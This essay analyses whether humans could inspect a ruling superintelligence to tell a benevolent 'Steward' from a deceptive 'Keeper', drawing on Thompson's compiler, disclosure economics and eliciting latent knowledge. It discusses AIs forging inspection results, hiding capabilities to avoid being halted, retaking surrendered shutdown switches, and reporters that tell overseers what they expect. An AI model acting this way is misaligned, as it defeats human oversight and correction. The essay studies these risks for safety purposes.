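The pseudonymous philosophy writer Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that people should eventually give most high-stakes decisions to AIs that revise their values in response to moral arguments, because AIs that permanently adopted twenty-first-century morality would preserve its mistakes. The essay's conditions for the handover include strong evidence that the AIs aren't scheming, which might come from interpretability. The AIs would also have to be willing to change their values, but only for good reasons.

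These conditions are hard to combine because an inspection before the handover would examine values that the AI is supposed to improve on later. The essay uses an example about how to judge the size of a population to show how much a change in values could matter. Under totalism, a population is better the more total welfare it contains. Under critical-level theories, an extra happy life is an improvement only if its welfare is above some threshold. The best possible world on a critical-level theory might have about 1% of the value that totalists think possible, and the totalists' best world might be actively bad on a critical-level theory. A ruler that sincerely switched from one theory to the other might therefore reorganize everything it governed.

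A Steward might conclude, for instance, that it could do more good by using its resources to create vast numbers of happy digital minds. It would still value people for their own sake, but it might give the hospitals less. Bentham's Bulldog suggests a deal in which current human values govern the nearby region of space and AIs pursue the greatest possible value farther away. The deal would protect people from the results of the ruler's reflection as long as the ruler kept to it.

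Inspectors could study how the ruler changes its mind by presenting copies of it with good and bad arguments and seeing which ones affect how it treats people. But they couldn't anticipate every argument it would encounter or come up with over a century. A ruler whose goals could never change would be easier to inspect once and for all, but it could never correct a moral error.

### Thompson's compiler

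People also have to trust whatever they use to read the weights. Ken Thompson explained why this is difficult in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). His example was a compiler, which translates source code that programmers can read into the binary code that a computer runs. A compiler is itself a program, so programmers use an existing compiler to translate the source code of the next one.

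Thompson altered a compiler so that when it translated the login program of the Unix operating system, it added a secret password that would let him into any account. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have noticed, so he made a second alteration that put both alterations into the new compiler whenever the compiler translated its own source code. He could then delete them from the source code. Programmers could read every line of source code for the compiler and the login program without finding anything wrong, yet each new compiler they built would still add the password.

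Ken Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." His example was a tampered compiler, but he could have used any program that handles other programs, or microcode, the basic instructions built into a processor. Tampering is harder to find at lower levels.

*Trusting Trust*, a set of programming notes, says that Thompson actually built the altered compiler and that a colleague noticed it. A mistake in Thompson's code made the compiler one byte longer each time it translated itself. People ruled by a superintelligence couldn't count on it to make a similar mistake.

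An inspector who uses a probe relies on the program that records the activations, the compiler that translated that program, the chip that runs it and the screen that shows the result. Even if the probe's source code were flawless, the screen could show a score of 2 when the ruler's activations actually scored 5, well above the alarm threshold. The inspector also couldn't follow Thompson's advice and do everything personally. Llama 4 Maverick uses about 17 billion of its weights for each word fragment. Someone who did one multiplication every ten seconds without stopping would need more than 5,000 years to check one fragment by hand.

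### Wheeler's answer

The computer scientist David A. Wheeler answered Thompson in his doctoral dissertation with a method called diverse double-compiling. To use it, people need a compiler's source code, an untrusted binary supposedly built from that source, and a second compiler from an independent maker.

1. They use the independent compiler to translate the source code. The result should do the same job as the suspect binary, but it will contain different instructions, because two compilers rarely translate a program in the same way.

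2. They use this result to translate the source code again. If the suspect binary is honest, the two programs now follow the same rules of translation, so the new binary should match it exactly.

3. They compare the new binary with the suspect one, bit by bit. Any difference means that something is wrong, though it could be an innocent fault.

If the source code was clean but someone had hidden a password trick in the suspect binary, the binary built with the independent compiler would lack the trick, and the two binaries would differ. The independent compiler may contain tricks of its own, as long as none of them affects this source code. So people can use an imperfect tool for the check if its faults differ from those of the tool they are checking.

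Wheeler's method could help people check the program that runs a probe. It can't check the ruler, because a trained network has no readable source code to compare it with. Comparing two interpretability tools is also less conclusive than comparing two binaries. Méloux and colleagues found that interpretability methods can produce different explanations of the same small network without any tampering, so a disagreement between two tools wouldn't prove that anyone had tampered with them. It would be better to run the same tool on the same weights on computers with different histories. If the tool calculated in whole numbers, as FlashProve does, all the computers should get exactly the same result.

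### What could stay out of the ruler's hands?

Such a comparison is only useful if at least one computer is independent of the ruler, and new computers would come from the ruler's factories. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a page from the research organization FAR.AI, explains that some current chips can produce a signed statement that nobody has tampered with the code they are running. But the signature is only as reliable as the company that makes the chip. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* adds that the guarantee for Nvidia's H100 chip doesn't cover sophisticated physical attacks. A ruler that owned the factory would have little need for such attacks, because it could design the chips itself.

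People might still have old computers from before the handover. These would be far too weak to run a superintelligence, but they could check the kind of proof FlashProve makes, because checking a proof is much easier than making one. Pogorelec reports that checking takes about 21 seconds on a single processor thread. Someone could keep an old laptop disconnected from every network, copy a proof onto it and use it to check work done in a data center that the ruler controlled.

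The same approach could in principle cover the inspection itself, since running a probe is also a calculation. 智东西 describes a similar idea from Anthropic, in which a company about to release software could first prove that a particular model had used at least a million word fragments looking for flaws in it and had found none. The ruler's own computers could run a probe on the committed weights and supply a proof of the score, so people would no longer have to trust those computers. FlashProve proves which word a model chose, so someone would have to build a version that proves what a probe found. A proof also wouldn't make a weak probe better at finding hidden goals.

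People would still have to trust the program that checks the proofs. FlashProve comes with two checkers, a fast one for daily use and a slow one written in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. The two checkers agreed on every test proof. But Claude helped build FlashProve, and Anthropic acknowledges that the technical paper, the mathematical version and the running code might not match. Pogorelec says someone has to read the Lean statements by hand to find out. So while people are still in charge, they are already using an AI system to help make the tools that would check AI systems.

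### People and records

Thompson suggested in the subtitle of his lecture that trusting the people who wrote the software may be more important than trusting the software. Under a ruling superintelligence, somebody would have to look after the old laptops, record the results and teach the next generation to read them.

Commitments, such as published fingerprints of records, can reveal later changes to those records. Suppose people print a fingerprint of each year's records in newspapers and keep copies of the newspapers in thousands of attics. If the ruler altered a year 12 entry in year 60, the records would no longer match the fingerprint in the old newspapers. But the fingerprint wouldn't reveal an entry that was already false when it was written.

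Experts are harder to protect. By the eightieth year, nearly all of them would have learned the subject from teachers who grew up under the ruler. If it had chosen the textbooks, every expert might miss the same problem and honestly report finding nothing wrong. A Keeper, which manages what people believe, would have little need to bribe or threaten the inspectors if it could educate them.

Today, employees of a company or government can reveal what it is hiding. That safeguard would disappear if machines did all the work in the ruler's data centers. But to control all the evidence, the ruler would have to control a great many people. Thousands of amateurs could each keep an old computer and a copy of the records, and a few honest ones would be enough to expose a false result. How much protection this gives depends on whether the ruler could find all the amateurs and whether anyone would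 believe them.

### How tampering changes the evidence

Suppose people think their ruler is equally likely to be a Steward or a Keeper, and they have a tool that catches 90% of Keepers and wrongly flags 5% of Stewards. That would be far better than any audit of hidden motives so far. If the ruler hasn't tampered with the tool, it gives a clean result for 10% of Keepers and 95% of Stewards, so the chance that a ruler with a clean result is a Keeper is 0.10/(0.10 + 0.95), or about 10%.

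Now suppose there is a probability c that a Keeper would control the tool and make it give a clean result every time, while a Steward would leave the tool alone. A Keeper then gets a clean result either because it controls the tool, with probability c, or because it doesn't control the tool but the tool misses it, with probability 0.1 × (1 − c). If c is 50%, these add up to 0.55, and the chance of a Keeper after a clean result is 0.55/(0.55 + 0.95), or 37%.

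| Chance that a Keeper controls the tool | Chance that a Keeper gets a clean result | Chance of a Keeper after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 10% |
| 10% | 19% | 17% |
| 50% | 55% | 37% |
| 100% | 100% | 51% |

In the last row, the clean result makes people very slightly more suspicious, because a Keeper would always get one, while a Steward that left the tool alone would occasionally get a false alarm. An alarm in this case would therefore show that the ruler was a Steward.

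Improving the tool makes little difference while people doubt who controls it. If c is 50% and the tool catches 99.9% of Keepers instead of 90%, the chance of a Keeper after a clean result falls only from 37% to 35%. Keeping the original tool and reducing c to 10% would lower that chance to 17%.

An alarm remains strong evidence as long as there is some chance that the ruler hasn't tampered with the tool. With c at 50%, an alarm means a 90% chance of a Keeper, compared with 95% when people know the ruler hasn't tampered with it. So possible tampering mainly weakens the reassuring result, which people under a well-behaved ruler would most like to rely on.

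### Sealing tools before the handover

People could prepare for a ruler that tries to control the instruments by building them before the handover, when the ruler would have no factories. They could publish the fingerprints of the programs and store copies in many places, along with computers to run them. They could also keep some of the tools secret, because training a system against a monitor that reads its internals can make the monitor less reliable.

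People could trust the inspection tools only if they had sealed the code before AI systems were writing most of it. Otherwise, the future ruler or its predecessors might already have influenced it. But tools that old would have been built for much simpler models. A probe that depends on particular layers of a particular network, for example, is useless on a different design.

Suppose sealing a tool reduces the chance that a Keeper controls it from 50% to 10%, but the sealed tool is old and catches only 40% of the Keepers that don't control it, instead of 90%. A Keeper then gets a clean result with probability 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.60, or 0.64. After a clean result, the chance that the ruler is a Keeper is 0.64/(0.64 + 0.95), or 40%, which is slightly worse than the 37% for the newer tool that people trusted less.

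General tools would stay useful for longer. A program that multiplies numbers correctly will still do so in a hundred years, whatever the ruler's design. The same is true of a program that checks proofs, unless someone breaks the cryptography the proofs rely on. People could therefore seal the simplest parts of the inspection and develop the rest later, though they would have to do so while the ruler was in power.

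### Several tools

Using several tools helps if different people control them. Suppose people have three tools, each of which catches 90% of Keepers and wrongly flags 5% of Stewards when the ruler doesn't control it. A Keeper has an independent 50% chance of controlling each tool and making it give a clean result. All three tools then give clean results for about 17% of Keepers (0.55³) and 86% of Stewards (0.95³). If Keepers and Stewards were equally likely beforehand, three clean results leave only about a 16% chance that the ruler is a Keeper.

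But a ruler that could take over one tool could probably take over the others in the same way. If there is a 50% chance that a Keeper controls all three tools and a 50% chance that it controls none, three clean results leave a 37% chance of a Keeper, the same as a clean result from one tool. Three laboratories using different methods would be no better than one if they all bought their chips from the ruler.

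This is also the weak point in applying Wheeler's method. He could find an independent compiler because competing companies and volunteers had written compilers for their own reasons, and none of them controlled the rest. People could preserve that kind of variety before the handover by keeping tools from rival countries that run on different makes of chip. Any variety they didn't preserve would be hard to recreate afterwards.

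### Rival AIs

Another superintelligence that the ruler doesn't control might be a more capable inspector. It could understand the ruler's design, keep up with its changes and notice tampering that people would miss. But it would have its own goals, and people might know no more about them than about the ruler's.

Suppose the rival wants people to turn against the ruler, so it accuses 99% of Keepers and 90% of Stewards. An accusation raises the chance that the ruler is a Keeper only from 50% to 52%, because the rival would probably have accused a Steward too. The absence of an accusation is much more informative and lowers the chance to about 9%. People reason similarly when opponents search a politician's past and find nothing.

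The two systems might also make a deal. If there is a 50% chance that a Keeper would make a deal for the rival's silence, and a Steward never would, the rival stays silent about 50.5% of Keepers and 10% of Stewards. Its silence then raises the chance that the ruler is a Keeper to 0.505/(0.505 + 0.10), or 83%. Silence could therefore be reassuring or alarming, depending on whether the rival and the ruler had anything to offer each other.

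People would do better to ask the rival for evidence they could check for themselves. For example, the rival might tell them which belief to change in the hospital test. They wouldn't have to trust the rival's motives, but they would need a genuine copy of the ruler and a computer the ruler didn't control.

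## What would it show if the ruler allowed or refused inspection?

After the handover, people can examine the ruler's internals only if it lets them. They could still ask, and learn from its answer as they do from the rest of its conduct. A Steward and a Keeper build the same hospitals, but they might answer this request differently, because only the Keeper has a goal to hide.

Refusing an inspection might seem like a confession, since an honest ruler would apparently have nothing to fear from one. Two economics papers make versions of this argument about sellers who know more about their goods than buyers do: Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981).

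### Why silence can give a ruler away

Grossman imagines a seller of closed boxes that each hold up to 100 apples. The seller is not allowed to lie, but he can state the exact number, state a minimum or say nothing. If he says nothing, buyers should conclude that the box is empty, because if it held even three apples, he would have gained by saying "at least three". By the same reasoning, if he says "at least six", the box must hold exactly six.

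Rulers could face the same pressure to disclose. Suppose every possible ruler has a score from 0 to 100 for how well it would treat people once they were no longer useful to it, and all scores are equally likely. Each ruler knows its score, can prove it, and wants people to think as well of it as possible. If they all stay silent, people assume the average score, 50, so every ruler above 50 gains by proving its score. People then assume a silent ruler scores between 0 and 50, or 25 on average, so rulers above 25 gain by proving theirs. The average for silent rulers falls to 12.5, then 6.25, and so on, until only a ruler with a score of 0 has no reason to disclose it.

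Economists call this unraveling. If all rulers above some score T disclose, people assume that a silent ruler scores T/2 on average, so a ruler just below T does better by disclosing too, unless T is 0. Milgrom uses "extreme skepticism" to describe a buyer's assumption that a salesman withholds only very unfavorable information. If the argument held for rulers, every Steward would volunteer for inspection, and any ruler that refused would be a Keeper.

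### What the argument takes for granted

The seller must be able to prove the quality of his goods. Grossman contrasts a box of oranges, which anyone can count, with a doctor who might have to give a patient four years of medical training to explain his contribution to the study of ulcers. A ruler's concern for people is more like the doctor's skill than the number of oranges. Anthropic's auditors usually missed a planted motive even with their newest tool, so a Steward that opened itself completely to such tools would still prove little.

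Grossman's argument also assumes that sellers don't lie, because a buyer can return a diamond that weighs less than the seller guaranteed. Nobody could enforce such a guarantee against a ruler. A Keeper that controlled the instruments could forge a clean result, so it would agree to an inspection as readily as a Steward would.

Buyers must also notice when the seller leaves something out. Milgrom notes that his model in effect lets the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." People would find this hard to verify about a ruler that opened nine data centers and kept a tenth secret. Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a limited number of facts, and finds that the seller can then report the most favorable ones. If the ruler chose which of its decisions people studied, they would see the kindest ones, so they should insist on a random sample.

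Finally, proof must cost the seller nothing. Smith explains in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* what happens when it does cost something. Suppose a ruler loses the equivalent of 10 points by proving its score. A ruler at the threshold score T is indifferent between proof and silence when T − 10 equals T/2, so T is 20. Rulers below 20 stay silent, and their average score is 10. If the loss is 40 points, every ruler below 80 stays silent and their average is 40, not much worse than the average of 50 that people assumed at the start. If the loss is above 50, no ruler discloses anything. So people learn less from a refusal if a good ruler would lose a lot by being inspected.

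### When some rulers can't prove anything

Unraveling also requires everyone to know that the ruler could provide proof. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information whose release wouldn't affect their firm's future earnings. In the version of his model that Smith presents, some managers have no information and can't prove it. Investors can't distinguish them from managers hiding bad news, so managers with bad news can stay silent.

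A good ruler might similarly be unable to prove that it is good, perhaps because no human tool can read its design. Suppose this applies to 500 out of 1,000 possible rulers, regardless of their scores, and people can't tell which ones. These 500 have an average score of 50. Of the other 500, about 207 score below about 41 and choose to stay silent, and their average score is about 21. The average for all 707 silent rulers is (500 × 50 + 207 × 21)/707, or about 41, which is why the threshold for staying silent is also about 41. A ruler that would abandon people completely, with a score of 0, can refuse an inspection and be treated as if it had scored 41.

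If only one ruler in ten is unable to prove its score, a ruler that stays silent can be expected to score about 24. That is much lower, but silence is still far from proof that the ruler's goals are bad.

### Why a Steward might refuse

A Steward that could open itself to inspection might still have good reasons to refuse, such as security. People would need to study its weights to learn whether it was kind, but a rival superintelligence that obtained those weights could search them for inputs that would mislead the Steward.

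Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, prove a related result about an AI that gives public advice to a defender and an attacker. Suppose the advice is always enough for the defender to work out her best strategy. Then an attacker who can compute everything she can, and can also solve ordinary systems of linear equations, can always work out his best strategy too. (The proof covers games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, apart from rare special cases.)

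Mattsson and colleagues give a simpler example in which two players each search one of two places for a treasure. A player who is alone in choosing the right place gets all of it, and otherwise they share it equally. If neither knows where the treasure is, each can expect half on average. If the AI tells only one player, the defender, her expected share rises to three quarters, but if it tells both, her share is half again. They also describe a game in which the AI can help only the defender by revealing just part of what it knows. A Steward with enemies might likewise find something it could safely show, such as a proof of one probe's score.

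The ruler might also refuse inspection to protect people's privacy. The activations behind a decision about one man's treatment might encode his diagnosis, his debts and what he had told his doctor in confidence. Inspectors who read them would learn all of this about him, and about everyone else in the hospital.

The Steward might also worry that inspectors would misunderstand what they found. It has to plan for droughts, including which districts would get water if there wasn't enough for all of them. An inspector who saw only that calculation might announce that the ruler intended to let a district die of thirst. If there were a 5% chance of such a false alarm, and the riots that followed would kill 10,000 people, the Steward would expect the inspection to cause 500 deaths on average. It also knows that it isn't a Keeper, so in its view the inspection can't achieve people's main aim, which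 is to expose one.

A Keeper could give all the same reasons, so the reasons tell people little. They would learn more from whether the refusal goes further than the reason requires. If the ruler is worried about privacy, it could let inspectors watch a copy make decisions about invented patients. If it is worried about riots, it could ask them to check their findings for five years before publishing. If it rejects these offers too, part of its refusal is unexplained, and people can reasonably be suspicious of that part. Security is the hardest reason to test, because it could be used to justify refusing almost any inspection and the ruler knows far more about the threats it faces than its subjects do.

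Before the handover, an AI has a further motive for secrecy. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models AIs that people would halt if they knew the AIs' true capabilities. If highly capable AIs are not too common, all of them hide their abilities whenever they expect to gain more from hiding than they lose by it. For example, if continuing to operate is worth 100 to an AI and evaluators have a 30% chance of catching it, its expected gain from hiding is 70, so it hides if it would lose less than that by doing so. The same is true of an AI with good goals that values continuing its work, so concealment isn't evidence of bad goals. After the handover, nobody can halt the ruler, so a Steward no longer has this reason to hide.

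### What consent is worth

If people initially think a Steward and a Keeper are equally likely, what they should infer from the ruler's answer depends on how often each kind would refuse inspection. These invented cases show what people should believe after the answer but before any inspection.

| Stewards that would refuse | Keepers that would refuse | Chance of a Keeper after a refusal | Chance of a Keeper after consent |
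|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 50% | 100% | 67% | 0% |
| 20% | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 10% | 17% | 64% |

The top row follows from unraveling. In the next row, half of all Stewards have good reasons to refuse, so a refusal is worrying but not conclusive. If most Keepers can forge a clean result and many Stewards are reluctant to expose their patients' secrets, as in the bottom row, consent is more suspicious than refusal.

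*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) explains when people can rely on a signal of this kind. Spence considers an employer who can't tell which applicants are more productive but can see how much education they have. Education distinguishes them only if it costs the less productive applicants more. In his example, the employer pays 2 to anyone with enough education and 1 to everyone else. Suppose the required education costs a less productive applicant 1.5 in money and effort, and a more productive one 0.75. The less productive applicant would be left with 0.5 after getting it, so he goes without and takes 1. The more productive applicant gets it and is left with 1.25. If it cost both 0.75, both would get it and the employer couldn't tell them apart.

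Agreeing to an inspection that the ruler can't rig meets Spence's condition, because a Keeper could lose its workers' cooperation by agreeing, while a Steward loses much less. If a Keeper can easily rig the inspection, it loses almost nothing by agreeing, so people can't use the ruler's agreement to tell whether it is a Keeper or a Steward.

The ruler could instead try to show its goodwill by giving up something valuable. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine this idea for a country that is about to gain an overwhelming advantage from AI and wants to convince its rivals that it won't destroy them. They conclude that a large up-front sacrifice is a poor signal. An aggressive country gains more than a restrained one if its rivals don't attack first, so it will sacrifice at least as much to seem restrained. A Keeper that needs a calm workforce for its construction project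 might likewise give up more than a Steward to win people's trust. A ruler with the resources of several planets would also give up very little by building a thousand hospitals.

### Giving up power

A better signal would be an act that could seriously harm a Keeper's interests but would do little harm to a Steward's. The ruler might give up its power to alter the instruments, for instance by handing a chip factory to human engineers and withdrawing its own machines. A Keeper would then risk exposure, while a Steward that would never have tampered with the instruments would lose little beyond the ability to correct a false alarm.

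The ruler could go further and restore people's power to remove it, perhaps by giving them sole control of switches that cut the electricity to its data centers. If this worked, the superintelligence would by definition no longer be a ruler. A Steward would risk only being removed by mistake, but a Keeper would risk its whole project, because people could shut it down on the day it closed the hospitals.

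Working switches would also make it less important to know the ruler's goals. Grossman makes a similar point about warranties. A buyer can't easily judge how well a car is built, but can easily see whether it breaks down. If the car is worth $20,000 when it works and $5,000 when it doesn't, a warranty that pays $15,000 after a breakdown leaves the buyer equally well off either way, so the buyer doesn't need to know how good the car is. The switches would be a less complete guarantee, because a Keeper might do a lot of damage before anyone reached them.

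### Could the ruler take it back?

A manufacturer can't easily escape a warranty, because a court will enforce it. But a ruler might be able to take back any power it surrendered, and the easier that would be, the less the surrender would show about its goals.

Suppose either ruler values people's trust at 30, and a Keeper values its construction project at 1,000. The Keeper could hand over the switches now and plan to seize them in the hundredth year. If the seizure has a 10% chance of failing, the Keeper expects to lose 100 by handing them over, so it refuses. If the chance is 1%, it expects to lose only 10, so it agrees. A Steward that values its continued government at 1,000, and sees a 2% chance that people will remove it by mistake, expects to lose 20, so it agrees too. The offer therefore distinguishes the two only if the Keeper's chance of failure is above 3%. A superintelligence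 that understood the switches better than the engineers guarding them could probably reduce its chance of failure well below that. If it was certain to succeed, it would give up nothing by agreeing, and people would hold their power only as long as it allowed.

Patell and Guest discuss a way to make such a seizure harder. A country could keep many of its AI chips in a place it doesn't control and use them remotely. If it attacked anyone, whoever held the chips could destroy them. It might try to take them back by force, but it would have to strike the chips and its victim at the same time. People could hold some of the ruler's chips on the same terms. This would help against an open attack but would help less against a ruler that had quietly built replacements or tampered with the switches years earlier.

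A ruler might also try to make its surrender of power irreversible. Patell and Guest use the term *foreclosure guarantee* for a step a country takes to make a future attack by it difficult or impossible, such as building AI systems that would always refuse to help with one. The country's rivals could trust this step only if they confirmed that those systems would refuse, that no hidden system existed, and that no successor would behave differently. A ruler's subjects would face the same three problems. They would have to solve much of the original inspection problem before they could believe the surrender and use it as evidence of the ruler's goals.

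Even a genuine surrender could protect people less as the ruler grew. In Mohseni's model, people have two kinds of leverage over an AI that doesn't care about them: what their cooperation adds to its output, and how much of its output they could destroy. An agreement that leaves people as well off as they were before AI is possible only if these two shares of output add up to more than the share of resources people need to live that well. Suppose people need 10%. If their work adds 4% and the switches would let them destroy 8%, the total is 12%, and such an agreement is possible. If machines then replace the workers and the ruler's output grows tenfold, while the switches still control the same equipment, the total falls to 0.8%. For an agreement to remain possible, people would have to need a far smaller share or gain control of far more equipment.

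An independent guardian could protect the switches, but it would have to be strong enough to resist a superintelligence. Mohseni argues that once people have lost their leverage, only another AI or a constraint inside the superintelligence could enforce a law against it. People would then have to ask about the guardian's goals too. Mohseni therefore recommends making binding commitments while people can still halt the move to more capable AI, because the AI will have more bargaining power later.

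## Could humans understand what an honest instrument showed?

Suppose the ruler agrees to an inspection and gives up all control over it. The inspectors have the ruler's actual weights, and their instruments show exactly what is there. The inspectors might still be unable to tell whether the ruler is a Steward or a Keeper.

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) distinguishes two reasons why people might be unable to follow a superintelligence's reasoning. *Opacity* means they lack the tools to see the reasoning. *Incomprehensibility* means they can see all of it, but it involves steps that human minds can't follow. Better interpretability tools might fix opacity but not incomprehensibility.

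Rost's example of opacity alone is COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will commit another crime. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult it when sentencing if they were warned about its limitations. Defendants couldn't see how it worked, but only because its developer called the method a trade secret. The statistics were simple, and later research found that the program predicted no better than untrained volunteers given very little information. A judge's 200-page opinion is also comprehensible, because a patient reader with the same kind of mind as the judge could get through it.

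Rost expects a superintelligence to be different. If it governs better than people because it can think in ways they can't, it would lose that advantage by thinking only in ways they can follow. In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2019) argued that advanced AIs would be unable to explain some of their decisions accurately, and that people would fail to understand some of the accurate explanations. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the researcher Bill Hibbard's conclusion that if we can't comprehend such systems' thoughts, we won't be able to resolve conflicts between their interests and ours.

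### A strange plan with a simple aim

Hibbard's conclusion may be too quick. Someone who loses to a chess program can't follow its calculations, but knows that it is trying to win. The Keeper's construction project might depend on physics that no human could learn, but a child could understand the Keeper's goal: "finish the project, and look after people until they are no longer useful". People don't need to follow the ruler's plans to tell a Steward from a Keeper, as long as they can find out what those plans are for.

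The harder case is a goal that uses concepts people lack. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that predicts the distant future of a society from unfamiliar principles about how ideas spread, without considering what any individual wants or believes. They worry even more about messier mismatches, in which people wouldn't recognize the AI's internal categories as concepts at all.

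Suppose a ruler tries to maximize a quantity Q, which is human flourishing plus something else that people have no word for. An honest instrument translates Q as "flourishing", the closest English word. Inspectors then test a copy of the ruler on policies that score between 0 and 100 for flourishing but only between 0 and 1 for the nameless part, so the copy nearly always chooses the policy that makes people flourish most. In its eightieth year, the ruler thinks of a policy that scores 10 for flourishing and 500 for the nameless part, and adopts it.

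But people may not need to share the ruler's concepts to get an answer in their own. Christiano and his co-writers consider an AI that keeps track of what is at every point in space and has no concept of an object being "in the room". Someone could still answer "Is the diamond in the room?" by checking every point inside the walls for a diamond. They also think the right translation from the AI's concepts to human ones might be obvious once people found it. If aliens gave us the code for a simulation of our whole world, we might need only a few years to work out which parts were chairs and people, even if discovering the code ourselves would have taken tens of thousands of years.

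A question such as "Will the hospitals still treat people who can't work?" might have an answer of this kind, whatever Q is. The question "Does the ruler value people for their own sake?" is less promising, since nobody knows which points to check.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

People can sometimes learn a machine's concepts. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) describes an attempt to teach chess champions some of the concepts used by AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that became far better than any person at chess by playing against itself.

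The researchers looked for directions in AlphaZero's activations that separated the lines of play it preferred from those it rejected, and treated each direction as a possible concept. They kept only concepts that were new and teachable. They judged novelty by comparing AlphaZero's games with human ones, and teachability by testing whether a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn the concept from example positions and apply it to others.

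Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then worked through 36 to 48 puzzles each. They first tried to solve puzzles without help, then studied puzzles together with AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four did better in the last phase than in the first, by 42, 25, 16 and 6 percentage points, though they did not learn one of the concepts. If the puzzles were split evenly, each phase had only 12 to 16, so these gains amount to between one and five extra correct answers per player. Some of the improvement could come from luck or from practice with an unusual kind of puzzle. In the version published in the journal *PNAS*, Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) call the study preliminary and the result a proof of concept.

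The study is still encouraging, because it suggests that people can learn to understand some seemingly incomprehensible moves if they see enough examples. But it excluded any concept that another network couldn't learn from examples, so it can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge humans are unable to learn. The pupils were also among the best chess players ever, and nobody has comparable experience of running a planet.

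The biggest difference is that the grandmasters already knew AlphaZero's goal and learned new ways to reach it, whereas a ruler's inspectors would be trying to learn the goal itself. As in the third phase, the inspectors could test their understanding of Q by predicting what a copy of the ruler would do in new situations. But with the invented numbers above, they would pass every such test until someone thought of the policy that scored 500.

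### The diamond in the vault

People might train a system to read the ruler's internals and answer questions in plain language, instead of learning the ruler's concepts themselves. Christiano, Cotra and Xu use the example of an AI that guards a diamond to explain what could go wrong.

The diamond sits in a vault full of sensors and machinery. A prediction model receives the camera footage so far and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The AI considers many possible actions and carries out those whose predicted footage looks best to people. Many of these actions are too complicated for people to follow. Some might replace the diamond with a fake, or interfere with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond after a thief has taken the real one. The footage would look perfect, but the prediction model seems to contain information about the trick, because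 it had to take the trick into account to predict the footage correctly.

People could add a *reporter*, a component that uses the model's internal computations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" They would train it on simple cases in which they were sure of the answer. But this training could produce either a *direct translator*, which puts the model's internal information about the diamond into words, or a *human simulator*, which predicts what a person who saw the footage would believe and gives that as its answer.

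Both reporters answer every simple question correctly, so the training doesn't favor the direct translator. They disagree only when a trick is too good for people to notice. The direct translator then reports that the diamond is gone, and the human simulator reports that it is safe.

Human error makes matters worse. Suppose people answer 1,000 training questions and get 10 wrong. The human simulator reproduces their mistakes and scores 1,000, while the direct translator scores 990. The training therefore favors the reporter that tells people what they already think.

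Under a ruling superintelligence, people might train a reporter to answer questions about the ruler's motives, using cases where they felt sure of the answer. If they had lived well for eighty years and believed they had a Steward, a human simulator would report that they had a Steward, even if nobody had tampered with it and the Keeper did not know it existed.

### Attempts to get the direct translator

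Christiano and his coauthors search for a training method through a game in which a "builder" proposes a method and a "breaker" describes a case where it fails. They reject a method if the failure is plausible, because a method that works on today's systems may fail once systems become more capable than people.

The builder might ask one person to operate the vault and try to fool the others, then label each case truthfully. A reporter that simulated an ordinary observer would then get some answers wrong. The breaker replies that the reporter could instead simulate an observer who checks for every trick a human could think of. That reporter would still miss a trick that relied on physics unknown to humans.

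AI assistants could teach people the missing physics. But training a network may take much less computing than gaining the same knowledge through science, so explaining everything the ruling AI knows could take far more computing than creating it did.

The builder could also favor simpler reporters, since simulating a human sounds more complicated than looking up a fact. This might work with a small model. But as the model grows, translating its concepts into ours can take more and more instructions, while simulating a human takes the same number. If the simulator needs a billion instructions, the builder would get the translator when it needs ten million, but the simulator when the translator needs ten billion.

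Other researchers submitted further ideas to a prize competition. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more, on the grounds that a human simulator keeps repeating that all is well. But a reporter could get the reward by picking at random among the stories that fit the footage.

None of this proves the problem insoluble, and Christiano and his co-writers were optimistic about making progress. The Alignment Research Center later tried to avoid translation altogether. Its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* aims to distinguish a real diamond from a tampered camera by how the model arrives at its prediction. The footage usually shows a diamond because there is one. If the model predicts the same footage for a different reason, an alarm should go off, even if nobody can explain that reason. This method would suit a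 ruler that at first treated people well for their own sake and later did so for another reason. A ruler that had been a Keeper from the beginning would set off no alarm, because its usual reason would already be the bad one.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) describes a different method, in which researchers tell a model during training how easily its judge can be fooled, then later ask it to answer for a judge who can't be. In one experiment, a model had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was right. The training often rewarded it for agreeing with wrong answers, and the prompt stated how suggestible the judge was. The researchers then tested the model with a prompt it had never seen in training, which described a judge who wasn't suggestible at all. It agreed with wrong answers 22% of the time on average, compared with 48%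 after ordinary training.

A reporter trained this way might learn to answer for an observer who is never deceived. But in three of the nine training runs, the model kept agreeing with the user. The researchers could tell which three because they could check the addition themselves.

### Machines that translate machines

Anthropic's natural language autoencoder is already a kind of reporter, since it describes a model's activations in words. Its descriptions sometimes include made-up details, because they only have to let a second model reconstruct the activations.

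Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, measured how much this matters by taking descriptions from a public autoencoder, changing one specific claim at a time to a false one, and checking whether the rebuilt activation got worse. It did for only about 2% of the claims. The true figure is probably higher, because the test isn't very sensitive, but the rebuilt activation clearly depended mostly on the gist of the descriptions.

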